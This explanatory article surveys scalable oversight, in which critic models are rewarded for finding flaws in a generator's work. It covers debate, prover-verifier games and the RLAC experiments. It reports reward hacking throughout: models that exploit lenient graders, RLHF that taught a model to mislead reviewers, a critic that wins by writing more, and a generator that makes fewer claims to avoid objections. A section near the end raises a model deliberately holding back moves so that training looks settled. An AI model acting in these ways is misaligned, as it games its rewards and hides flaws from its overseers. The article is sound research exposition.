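# Supervising AI with critics that are rewarded for finding its flaws

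## Why one AI is used to check another

Developers train AI systems largely by scoring their work, and some of that work is now too long or too difficult for people to score well. One proposed remedy is to train a second AI, called the critic, to look for flaws in the first one's work. The critic is rewarded when a flaw is found, and the first AI, called the generator, is rewarded otherwise. A third party, the arbiter, decides whether an alleged flaw is real. The method is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI work that people cannot reliably check unaided.

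Even a few lines of code can contain an error that is easy to miss. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer checked whether the file's full path started with the directory's name. This looks right and passes the obvious tests, because the function opens files inside the directory and refuses files in unrelated folders. But the path of a folder called "/safedir_old" starts with the same characters, so the function would also open any file in that folder.

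If that line were buried in a program of ten thousand lines, a reviewer would probably approve the whole thing. Worse bugs have gone unnoticed despite far more scrutiny. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes two that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. The other was a 16-year-old bug in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times without catching the problem.

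### What a reviewer's approval teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times and a scorer gives each attempt a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model shifts towards whatever scores well. The reward doesn't include the reasons for the score, so if a reviewer approves the program with the path bug, training treats it like a correct program and strengthens the habits that produced it, including those that caused the bug.

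The scores can come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare outputs. Because they can't rate every attempt, developers usually train a reward model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model does the grading. This is cheaper, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward then inherits the grader's blind spots. For a few kinds of task, a program can do the scoring by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running code against tests. These scores are closer to ground truth, meaning the correct verdict, known independently of the models and the arbiter, but they are not always very close. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that even carefully curated coding benchmarks typically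 have three to five tests per problem, so a flawed program can pass by luck.

Every scorer makes mistakes. Random mistakes mostly average out over many attempts and only slow the learning down, but when a scorer systematically approves a certain kind of wrong answer, it rewards the model for giving such answers. The result is reward hacking, in which the model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, uses the term broadly to include exploiting learned graders and visible test cases, tampering with the environment in which the tests run, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures.

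Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect of training on human reviewers. To imitate a hurried reviewer, they rewarded a small model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a programming problem. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Training raised their approval rate by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how often the programs were right. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. The later programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on their own tests, and the wrong programs often passed all of them.

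The reward, which was based on two easy tests, seems to have been a reasonable substitute for the students' judgment, since it matched their verdicts about as well as they matched one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). The same pattern appeared on a reading task where the reward model had learned from the ordinary preferences of chatbot users. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting model misled reviewers far less, so the problem does seem to lie with the scorer. The programming task had ten reviewers and the model was small by present standards, so the direction of the result deserves more trust than its size.

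A model does not automatically exploit a flawed scorer, though. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, using other language models as judges. Some of these judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each pattern, the researchers multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. If a pattern appears in one answer in fifty and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, it earns about three undeserved rewards in a training step of 256 answers. A pattern that the judge always accepts, but that appears only once in a thousand answers, earns about one every four steps.

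That product mattered more than the judge's error rate alone. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest product took hold first. The pattern with the highest rate of wrong acceptance came first in only six. Reassuringly, the model hardly ever produced these patterns until the researchers planted them in its earlier training data, and control runs without the planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps. But exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a lucky acceptance is often the only reward in its group of attempts and so strongly influences what the model learns. Hard problems are also where people most need help with scoring.

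### Confirming a flaw and finding one

The main hope behind critics is that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) gave the example of a model that writes an entire code base. People are not good at finding all the bugs in one, but if a second model identifies a line and an input on which it fails, a person can check. With the path bug, a reviewer who is told "try a file in /safedir_old" can check the claim in a minute, with no training in security.

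In economic policy, a critic's objections may be hard to confirm, and Leike himself doubted whether anyone has a good system for telling which policies are good. Suppose a generator recommends a tax reform and a critic objects that it will discourage hiring. To confirm the objection, the reviewer needs a view on how employers respond to taxes, which is a good part of what made the recommendation hard to assess, and can't just type in an input as they might with software. McAleese and colleagues warn that even in software, a real bug can be spread over many lines and be hard to explain, a case they did not investigate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already raised the question of whether truth keeps its advantage over lies once statements are no longer easy to fact-check.

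Even if a flaw is easy to confirm once it has been pointed out, the critic must first find it. When a critic reports no flaws, the work may be correct, or the critic may be too weak to find what is wrong, and the two cases look the same. This is why researchers are interested in training critics hard, with their own reward for finding flaws.

### The generator, the critic and the arbiter

*RLAC* (2025) uses a simple version of the full arrangement. The generator writes a short biography, say of Michael Jackson. The critic picks out one claim that is probably wrong, and the arbiter checks it against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic receives 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. These rewards are opposed, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and constant-sum, meaning that they always add up to the same total.

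The arbiter here is a validator, which tests the objection against something outside the models, such as a reference text or the result of running some code. In other arrangements the arbiter is a judge, a person or an AI that decides by reading. Both can be wrong, since Wikipedia contains errors and a judge can be persuaded by better writing. To find out how often a judge is right, researchers use problems with known answers and keep those answers out of the training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, did this with competition-style mathematics. The design is sensible, but it doesn't test the method on the tasks it is meant for, which nobody can check.

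Critics are easily confused with other models that assess or attack AI work. A reward model, for example, also evaluates the generator's output, but it produces only a number, with no reason that anyone could check. A critic produces an objection that may be false, and the arbiter has to examine only that objection. Checking every fact in the biography would be more thorough but would take much more work.

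A helper also writes criticism, but its purpose is to improve the answer. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes training a model to detect errors and then suggest changes that lead to a correct revision. If the helper's reward depends on the improved work, it gains nothing by exposing a flaw that neither it nor the generator can fix, whereas a critic is rewarded for exposing that flaw. McAleese and colleagues make a related distinction between self-correction, which aims at better output, and scalable oversight, which aims at a better-informed judge.

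Red-teamers look for inputs that make a model misbehave, while a critic takes the input as given and looks for flaws in the model's response. This distinction also holds in programming, where the two can look alike. The critic in Code-A1 writes test cases, which contain inputs, but those inputs go to the program that the generator wrote, so the critic is still testing the generator's work.

### From generative adversarial networks to language-model critics

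*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) popularized the idea of training two models against each other. One network produced artificial samples, such as images of faces or handwritten digits, and a second estimated the probability that a given sample came from the real data. The paper compared them to counterfeiters and police. In theory, the contest ends when the artificial samples follow the same distribution as the real data and the second network can do no better than answer one half every time. No outside judge is needed because the training program has a record of which samples are real, but there is no such record of whether a long program is correct.

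*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies the contest to arguments. Two AIs take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper's example of counting primes shows how a judge might settle a question without working out the answer. Suppose one debater, Alice, overstates the number of primes below a million. The other, Bob, asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves. At least one of those counts must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about twenty rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number.

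That works because arithmetic splits neatly into parts and Bob knows which half is false. Irving and colleagues presented such results as analogies and said that the claim about lying had to be tested in each setting. They also recognized that an objection may itself be flawed, which is why debate allows many turns. Their experiment used no language. Two agents competed to influence an image classifier that received only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

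Four years later, language models could write the criticism themselves. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to imitate critiques written by people, mainly of summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. People who were shown such critiques found about 50% more flaws. McAleese and colleagues later trained critics by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on people's ratings of the critiques. In both projects the critic assisted human reviewers, and neither project trained a generator to withstand the criticism.

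Methods for training language-model critics and generators together appeared in late 2025 and 2026. Kenton and colleagues credit Radhakrishnan in 2023 and Arnesen and colleagues in 2024 with earlier work that trained debaters on questions with two possible answers. In November 2025, *RLAC* used a validator as arbiter and ran experiments on biographies and code. In March 2026, Code-A1 trained a model that writes programs against a separate model that writes tests for them. In August, Kenton and colleagues trained a single model in both roles before a weaker AI judge, without a validator. This reduced reward hacking compared with training on the judge's verdicts alone. They had to cap the length of the critiques, because in early trials without a cap the critic won almost every time by writing more.

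## How the opposed rewards work

In the basic game, as in the biography example, the critic receives 1 and the generator 0 if the arbiter upholds the objection, and the reverse if it doesn't. The reward can also be split. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge for eight verdicts on each solution and gave the generator the fraction that favored it, so six favorable verdicts gave the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

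Most of the relevant mathematics concerns zero-sum games, in which the two rewards always add up to zero. Here they add up to one, but subtracting a half from each reward makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's best choices.

### From many requirements to one objection

*RLAC* derives this game from the problem of checking work that has to meet many requirements. A requirement might be that a particular claim in a biography is true, or that a program properly handles one of its endless possible inputs. Let R(c) be 1 if the work meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't. The work is correct only if R(c) is 1 for every c, and training aims to make this as likely as possible.

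The derivation starts by multiplying all the R(c) together. The product is 1 if the work meets every requirement, and a single failure makes it 0. The smallest of the R(c) behaves in exactly the same way, so

work is correct = minimum over c of R(c)

This turns checking into a search, because one violated requirement settles the matter. The critic does the searching: it reads the work and picks a requirement. The average value of R over its picks can't be lower than the minimum, and it equals the minimum if the critic picks a violated requirement whenever there is one. The lowest average that any critic can reach is therefore the very quantity that training is meant to raise, which gives

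maximum over generators, minimum over critics, of the average R(c), where the critic picks c

In the basic game, the generator's reward is R(c) and the critic's is 1 − R(c). Irving and colleagues gave the two-move version of debate the same form. The first player wins if it has an answer that the judge will accept whatever the second player replies.

Suppose a biography makes twenty claims and two are false. A critic that picks one claim at random finds a false one a tenth of the time, so the generator averages 0.9 for work that should earn 0. With a perfect critic, it earns 0. A biography with no false claims earns 1 with either critic. So if the arbiter makes no mistakes, a weak critic overrates flawed work but never underrates correct work. A weak critic can also reward partial improvement. With random picks, the generator averages 0.5 for a biography with ten false claims and 0.95 for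 one with a single false claim, so it gains by removing nine of the ten errors, whereas a perfect critic gives both biographies 0.

The derivation takes the list of requirements as given. If the only requirement is that every claim be true, an empty page meets it, so the designer must also require a certain length or content. In practice, a critic may also object to something that was never a requirement, and the arbiter may agree.

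### What the generator learns from

To allow for such mistakes, let p be the probability that the arbiter upholds an objection to flawed work, and f the probability that it upholds an objection to correct work. Flawed work then earns 1 − p on average and correct work earns 1 − f. The difference is

(1 − f) − (1 − p) = p − f

Only this difference trains the generator toward correct work. Training compares attempts with one another, so a reward that good and bad attempts receive equally doesn't steer the generator toward either.

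If half of the generator's outputs are flawed, the critic's average reward is halfway between p and f, while the signal to the generator is p − f. With p = 0.7 and f = 0.1, the critic's average reward is 0.4 and the signal is 0.6. Suppose that after more training p = 0.9 and f = 0.8. The critic now exposes more of the flaws and its average reward has risen to 0.85, but the signal has fallen to 0.1 because correct work loses nearly as often as flawed work. Telling correct from flawed work by their rewards would now take about thirty times as many attempts. A developer who watched only the critic's reward would think that training was going well.

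The critic's average reward can also fall even though the critic is as good as before. With p = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the signal is strong, at 0.85. If the generator improves until only a tenth of its outputs are flawed, rather than half, the critic's average reward drops from 0.475 to 0.135, while the signal stays at 0.85.

The basic game rewards the critic for raising f, since a false alarm that the arbiter upholds earns as much as a real flaw. When half the outputs are flawed, raising f by ten points is worth as much to the critic as raising p by ten points. When only a tenth are flawed, raising f is worth nine times as much. The incentive to attack correct work therefore grows as the generator gets better. When a critic wins almost every time, as in the early trials by Kenton and colleagues, the signal must be small, whatever its objections look like. For example, if the critic wins 95% of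 the time against a generator that is right half the time, p − f can't be more than 0.1.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied the same difference, known as Youden's index, for noisy scorers in general. In their model of a common training algorithm, wrong answers gradually die out if the index is positive, and noise only slows this down. If the index is zero, the AI being trained drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. They tested this by corrupting the rewards of a small model that was learning to write Python programs. As predicted, its accuracy on new problems rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative.

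On this account a signal of 0.1 would be enough, given time, but only if it stayed at 0.1. Rad and colleagues note that the error rates may change when the scorer and the generator learn together, and the index then gives only the direction of learning at that moment. Their basic model also assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, but a critic is likely to miss some types of error more often than others. If p is 0.7 overall but only 0.05 for one type of error, and f is 0.1, work with that error earns 0.95 on average and correct work earns 0.9. Training will then encourage the error even though the average signal looks fine.

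It would help if more experiments reported p and f separately. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did something close to this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, without training any model. They compared a judge given only a model's defense of its own answer with a judge also given a critic's response. In three of five pairings of models, the critic made the judge 7.3 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer and barely changed how often it rejected right ones, so the signal grew by roughly 7 to 10 points. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting wrong answers the worse error, because it rewards the generator for flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. The model by Rad and colleagues doesn't support that distinction, because both errors shrink the index equally.

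Raising p without raising f seems hard. *Critique-RL* reports that critics whose reward depended only on how the revised answer turned out became either too cautious or too aggressive, and got little better at telling right answers from wrong ones. One response is to penalize the critic for false alarms. *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026) uses a reward under which the critic does best by objecting exactly when the proposal is wrong. In the basic game, by contrast, the critic earns nothing for staying silent, so it may as well always object.

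### Four tasks for a critic

Researchers have given critics quite different jobs under the same general scheme, and the job largely determines where f comes from.

| Critic's task | What settles the outcome | What must exist beforehand | How correct work can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell generated work from reference work | A record of which is which | Reference answers | Its style gives it away |
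| Name one violated requirement | A validator checks that requirement | A source or tool to check against | The source is wrong or incomplete |
| Write a test that fails | The program runs on the test | A way to know the right output | The expected output is wrong |
| Argue before a judge | The judge reads and decides | A judge able to follow the argument | The judge believes a false objection |

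The critic's task is to tell generated text from reference text, an idea taken from generative adversarial networks. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained a language model as both generator and critic, using only questions and expert answers. In the simplest version, the critic earns 1 for correctly identifying the source of an answer, and the generator earns 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for an expert's. As the generator gets close to the expert, the critic can only guess, which makes the rewards noisy. Cai and colleagues found that this noise destabilized training, so they showed the critic both answers side by side and let it declare a tie, which earned both roles a partial reward. The method works where no program can check the result. On poetry, with GPT-5 as the judge, its win rate against the experts' poems was 19.1 percentage points higher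 than that of the alternatives they tried.

The generator learns to resemble the expert, which is not quite the same as being right. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that if all expert work counts as good and all generated work as bad, the critic learns to recognize style. The paper's method therefore counts generated solutions as good when their answers agree with the expert's, and adds expert solutions with planted errors to the bad ones. Scalable oversight faces a further problem, because the critic may tell a better answer apart from the expert's as easily as a worse one, which leaves the generator little incentive to surpass the expert.

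Having the critic name one violated requirement is closest to the derivation above. RLAC's validator also checks that the claim the critic picked appears in the biography, so the critic gains nothing by attacking a claim the generator never made.

A failing test is even more concrete. For the path bug, a good test would request a file in "/safedir_old" and expect a refusal. But the critic has to supply the expected result, which may be wrong. In Code-A1, Wang and colleagues ran every test on a solution known to be correct and replaced any wrong expected result with the right one. The critic wrote five tests at a time, and the generator's reward rose with the share that its program passed. If the program fails one of the five, the generator loses only part of its reward, because the reward depends on the average result, whereas the derivation uses the minimum. The critic is also rewarded for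 writing valid tests, so the rewards aren't constant-sum.

Arguing before a judge requires no reference answers or checking tool. Irving and colleagues gave the example of choosing a vacation, where Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that Bob's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. No test would settle the choice, but a person can follow the argument. Bob's reply shows why a judge sometimes needs to hear more than one objection.

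In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge ruled on whether the generator's final answer was correct, not on whether the critic's objection was valid. A critic could therefore win with a false objection if the answer was wrong, and lose with a valid one if the generator had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Kenton and colleagues point out that this also makes the judge's work harder. Even after accepting that a step is wrong, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to find out whether the final answer is correct.

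### Prover-verifier games

A related line of research trains the checker. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trained a weak but trusted verifier to answer yes-or-no questions with advice from a stronger, untrusted prover. The verifier was rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover was rewarded whenever the verifier answered "yes", even if that was wrong. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the most convincing spot, and the verifier learned to look there and answer "no" if it found no plus.

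These rewards are not constant-sum, because the players are rewarded for the same outcome when the true answer is "yes" and have opposed rewards only when it is "no". The verifier is more like an arbiter that learns from ground truth, and is not a critic in the sense used here.

Anil and colleagues found that the outcome depends heavily on the order in which the players commit to their strategies. They studied equilibria, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, and the prover adapts, every equilibrium is a sound way of checking. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to reveal nothing useful, since the verifier would use any information to catch it out. If they commit at the same time, there can be a useless equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover.

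Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models and grade-school mathematics. They prompted one model to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They rewarded the helpful version for correct solutions that convinced a smaller verifier, and the sneaky version for incorrect solutions that did so. The verifier learned from the known answers. As training went on, people working under time pressure judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. The sneaky prover creates flaws for the verifier to learn from, whereas a critic looks for flaws already in the generator's work. More importantly, both projects used known answers to set the rewards, so the method doesn't carry over directly to work that nobody can check.

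### When the ideal game rewards correct work

When the correct answers aren't known, opposed rewards reliably push the generator towards correct work only if the critic can find the flaws, the arbiter rules correctly, and the generator and critic both come close to their best responses. A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most against what its opponent is doing.

Suitable games exist, at least in theory. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the player arguing for the correct answer can always secure the larger expected reward. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) states that in every equilibrium of a protocol, the AI that answers should be right on almost all questions. It matters that this standard covers every equilibrium, because a good one is not much use if training can settle into a bad one, such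 as the one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

If the critic can't find a flaw, the generator earns as much for flawed work as for correct work, and perhaps more if the critic sometimes flags correct work by mistake. The critic can be imperfect, but it has to know something the arbiter doesn't. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of critic and arbiter, and found that the critic helped only when it was better than the arbiter at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings where they were about equally good, the critic didn't help, and the arbiter checked the answer for itself much less often once it could read the critic's opinion. The rule is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it. Some flaws may also be beyond both the generator and the critic, even when each can tell that something is wrong.

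If the arbiter rules at random, p equals f and the signal is zero. When RLAC used random verdicts on the biographies, the generator ended up slightly less accurate than before training. If the arbiter upholds more objections to correct work than to flawed work, training makes the generator worse.

An arbiter can also fail without making any error of reasoning. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyzed a judge that draws perfect conclusions from the facts it receives but can take in only a limited number. If each debater may reveal as many facts as the question depends on, the honest one can reveal them all, and the judge reaches the right answer. If each may reveal fewer, the judge may not. Suppose the question is whether an even number of eleven switches are on, and each debater may reveal ten facts. If the honest debater reveals ten switches and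 the other talks about something irrelevant, the judge still can't tell, because the answer depends on the last switch.

The remaining condition, that both players come close to their best responses, depends on training. The critic has to learn to find the flaws it is capable of finding. The generator has to produce some correct attempts, because otherwise the rewards have nothing to reinforce. Even if a good equilibrium exists, training may circle around it without reaching it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates with a very simple two-player game.

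A capable model might also hold back deliberately. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show to argue that debate training had made a system safe, starting with evidence that training has reached an approximate equilibrium. They worry that a model might avoid certain good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. Training can't reinforce a move that the model never tries, so the rewards would stabilize and training would appear to have reached equilibrium. One check they suggest is to freeze one player and train its opponent further. If the frozen player's reward hardly falls, it was probably already playing near its best. But the opponent may be holding back as well, which is a particular concern when the same model plays both roles.

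## Critics whose claims are checked from outside

The biography game comes from *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic), which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, UC Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon University published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their generators and critics were small by present standards, with four to eight billion parameters.

### One round of training

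For biographies, the generator and the critic start as copies of the same model. The critic is told to find the sentence with the most clearly verifiable error and to reply in three lines: a reason, the sentence number, and the wrong claim in at most eight words. It has no option to reply that the biography is correct.

One of the paper's examples is an eight-sentence biography of Amina Wadud, a scholar of Islam. The sixth sentence calls her the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic flagged as false the first sentence's claim that Wadud is a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. After training, it flagged the sixth sentence, on the grounds that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York.

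The validator first confirms that the sentence makes the claim in question. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia, using part of FActScore, a widely used tool for measuring the accuracy of generated text. The untrained critic's objection passes the first step but should fail the second, because Wadud is a well-known American scholar. The trained critic's objection should pass both, and the generator then receives 0.

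In a full round, the generator writes ten biographies of Wadud and the critic attacks each of them. Suppose four survive and six don't. Pairing survivors with losers gives up to 24 pairs, and training makes the survivor in each pair more likely relative to the loser. The algorithm is called direct preference optimization, or DPO. For a biography a, let h(a) be the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the generator now gives to a, divided by the probability that it gave to a at the start of the round. Each pair then contributes

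loss = −log σ(β × (h(survivor) − h(loser)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the generator moves from its starting point. The loss shrinks as the survivor gains probability relative to the loser. The next round starts from the updated generator.

The generator learns only which of two whole texts won, without seeing the objection. Over many pairs, the false claim about the mosque should appear more often in the losing texts. If all ten biographies lose, there are no pairs, and the generator learns nothing about Wadud from that round.

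The critic learns in the same way, from pairs of objections. It writes four objections to each biography, and training favors the ones the validator upholds over the ones it rejects. The two objections to the Wadud biography would have formed such a pair if they had come from the same round. A false alarm therefore counts against the critic only if the validator upholds another of its objections to the same text. When a biography has no errors, the validator should reject all four objections, so the critic should learn nothing from it.

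In the paper's pseudocode, a single objection decides whether a biography survives, but in its discussion of the settings, a surviving biography is one that passed every check. The published totals are consistent with four checks per biography. Checking ten biographies of each of 120 people four times takes 4,800 checks per round, and the 76,800 checks in the largest run equal exactly 16 rounds.

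### What the method saves

The main comparison was with FactTune-FS, an earlier method that splits each biography into small claims, checks every one with FActScore and trains the generator to prefer texts with a higher share of supported claims. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 such claims, so checking only four avoids most of the work. The researchers trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. For the larger model, Qwen3-8B, factual precision (the share of claims that Wikipedia supported) rose from 0.653 to 0.889 with the critic and to 0.867 with FactTune-FS. Training with the critic took about 77,000 checks, compared with 439,000 for FactTune-FS. Four-sentence biographies contain only about 17 claims, and the saving was smaller. The critic method used 38,000 checks and reached a precision of 0.796, while FactTune-FS used 169,000 and reached 0.786.

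One reason *RLAC* gives for why fewer checks can produce a model that is at least as accurate is that exhaustive checking gives some statements extra weight by counting them several times. If a sentence calls Aaron Kwok a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor, the tool may extract separate claims that he is a singer, a Hong Kong singer and a renowned Hong Kong singer. Also, under exhaustive checking, a generator can raise its share of true claims by adding safe ones, but this doesn't help it against a critic that targets the weakest claim. The results fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. The generator trained with the critic made fewer false claims per biography than the one trained with exhaustive checking (3.0 against 3.8), but also slightly fewer true ones (24.3 against 25.1).

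The advantage in precision is modest. The researchers repeated the experiment three times only with the smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Its precision averaged 0.831 with the critic and 0.793 with exhaustive checking, with standard deviations of about 0.016. If the larger model varies as much, its difference of 0.022 could easily be due to chance. The saving in checks is better supported. Exhaustive checking used 5.7 times as many checks as the critic with both models on eight-sentence biographies, and 6.8 times as many when the smaller model wrote about medical conditions. Llama 3.1, a model from another family, also reached a given precision with fewer checks.

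A bigger worry is that FActScore served as both the validator and the final test, so training could have taught the generator to exploit the tool's mistakes without anyone noticing. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five other methods of training models to be accurate, and their results show how much factuality scores depend on the tool. When they checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for the methods that answer at length, and the ranking of the methods changed. On a common test, none of the five improved substantially on the untrained model. The critic's gain of 24 points in *RLAC* is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but it would be good to measure it with a different tool.

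The number of checks also leaves out the resources needed to train and run the critic. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, built their own version of the method and estimated that training the critic on every output would take about four times the resources of training the generator. They cut the critic's training data to avoid this. A critic that saves 26 of 30 checks is clearly worth having if each check takes an expert an afternoon, but it may not be if each takes a computer a fraction of a second.

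### Saying less instead of being right

To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on eight-sentence biographies with one part changed at a time.

| Training | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Trained critic, random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
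| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

*RLAC* says random verdicts destabilized training, but the drop from 0.619 to 0.607 is so small that the generator may have learned nothing, as the theory predicts when the signal is zero. Real validators seldom fail at random. Wikipedia, for example, has more gaps on obscure people than on famous ones, and this experiment didn't test the effect of such systematic errors.

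With a frozen critic, whose parameters stay the same while the generator learns, precision was 0.825, against 0.817 with the trained critic. That difference is about half the standard deviation between repeated runs, so the two critics are level on precision. But the generator lost 8.3 false claims and 1.9 true ones per biography with the frozen critic, while with the trained critic it lost 7.2 false claims and gained 2.0 true ones. The number of true claims varied by only about 0.3 between repeated runs, so the gap of nearly 4 true claims between the two critics is probably real.

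The game gives the generator a reason to make fewer claims. Suppose that each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false and that the critic never misses an error. A biography with 25 claims then has a 28% chance of passing, and one with 20 claims has a 36% chance. The reward gives no credit for the five extra claims in the longer biography. The researchers limited this evasion by telling the generator to write a fixed number of sentences, but it can still put fewer facts in each one.

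The generator has the same incentive with a trained critic, so it is a little surprising that it said more in that case. The paper attributes this to the critic's continual adaptation but doesn't explain how adaptation helps. One plausible explanation is that a frozen critic keeps attacking the same kinds of claim, such as academic posts or prizes, whether or not they are true, so the generator learns to leave them out. A critic that gets better at telling true claims from false ones stops attacking the true ones, so the generator can safely state them.

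The verdicts during training give this some support. The frozen critic's success rate quickly fell to about 19%, while the trained critic still succeeded about 40% of the time late in training. In the final test, about 18% of the claims were false in both cases, so the frozen critic did hardly better than if it had picked claims at random, while the trained critic did about twice as well. This comparison is rough because the success rates come from training and the shares of false claims come from the test.

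Models trained for accuracy by other methods, without a critic, show the same evasion. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model learned to avoid errors by giving brief, uninformative answers. Rewarding it for making more claims lengthened the answers, but gave the lowest accuracy of the approaches compared on three tests. In the experiments by Amatya and colleagues, the method with the highest precision on biographies produced answers averaging one sentence and 0.4 supported claims.

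Counting true claims, as in the table, exposes this trick but not the opposite one, padding. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points and also increased the number of supported claims. Yet the trained model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, apparently because some of their facts were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. Amatya and colleagues note that FActScore also gives credit for true claims that are beside the point. A critic could object to such claims if relevance were one of the requirements, but checking Wikipedia couldn't settle the dispute.

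### Checking programs against a simulated solution

For code, the critic's task is to find an input on which the program fails. In one of the paper's examples, the generator had to write a function that manages a drawing canvas made of filled and empty pixels. When the user enlarges the canvas, the function should fill the new area with empty pixels. The generator's function returned a blank canvas of the new size, which wiped out the drawing. The untrained critic proposed enlarging an empty canvas, which can't reveal the problem. The trained critic proposed enlarging a completely filled canvas from two by two pixels to three by three.

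The critic supplies only the input. Finding the right output requires a correct program for each problem, and the dataset didn't include any, so the researchers had a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, write solutions and kept those that passed the dataset's own tests. The validator runs the critic's input on the model-written solution and on the generator's program, and upholds the objection if the outputs differ or the generator's program crashes.

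If the simulated solution also erases the drawing, the outputs agree and the critic loses even though its objection is valid. The dataset's tests would catch the error only if one of them enlarged a canvas that already had something drawn on it. Shared mistakes like this are a real possibility, because the model that wrote the solutions was also one of the two generators in the experiment. Reassuringly, that generator's average result fell only from 56.6 to 56.5 when GPT-4o wrote the solutions instead.

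Those averages cover nine scores from standard coding benchmarks. Training with the critic raised the average from 50.8 to 53.2 for the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 55.1 to 56.6 for the version already trained to follow instructions. Training on the dataset's fixed tests gave 52.3 and 55.9, so the critic's advantage was less than a point in both cases. Training with a reward model did worse than either method, and lowered the base version's average to 49.1.

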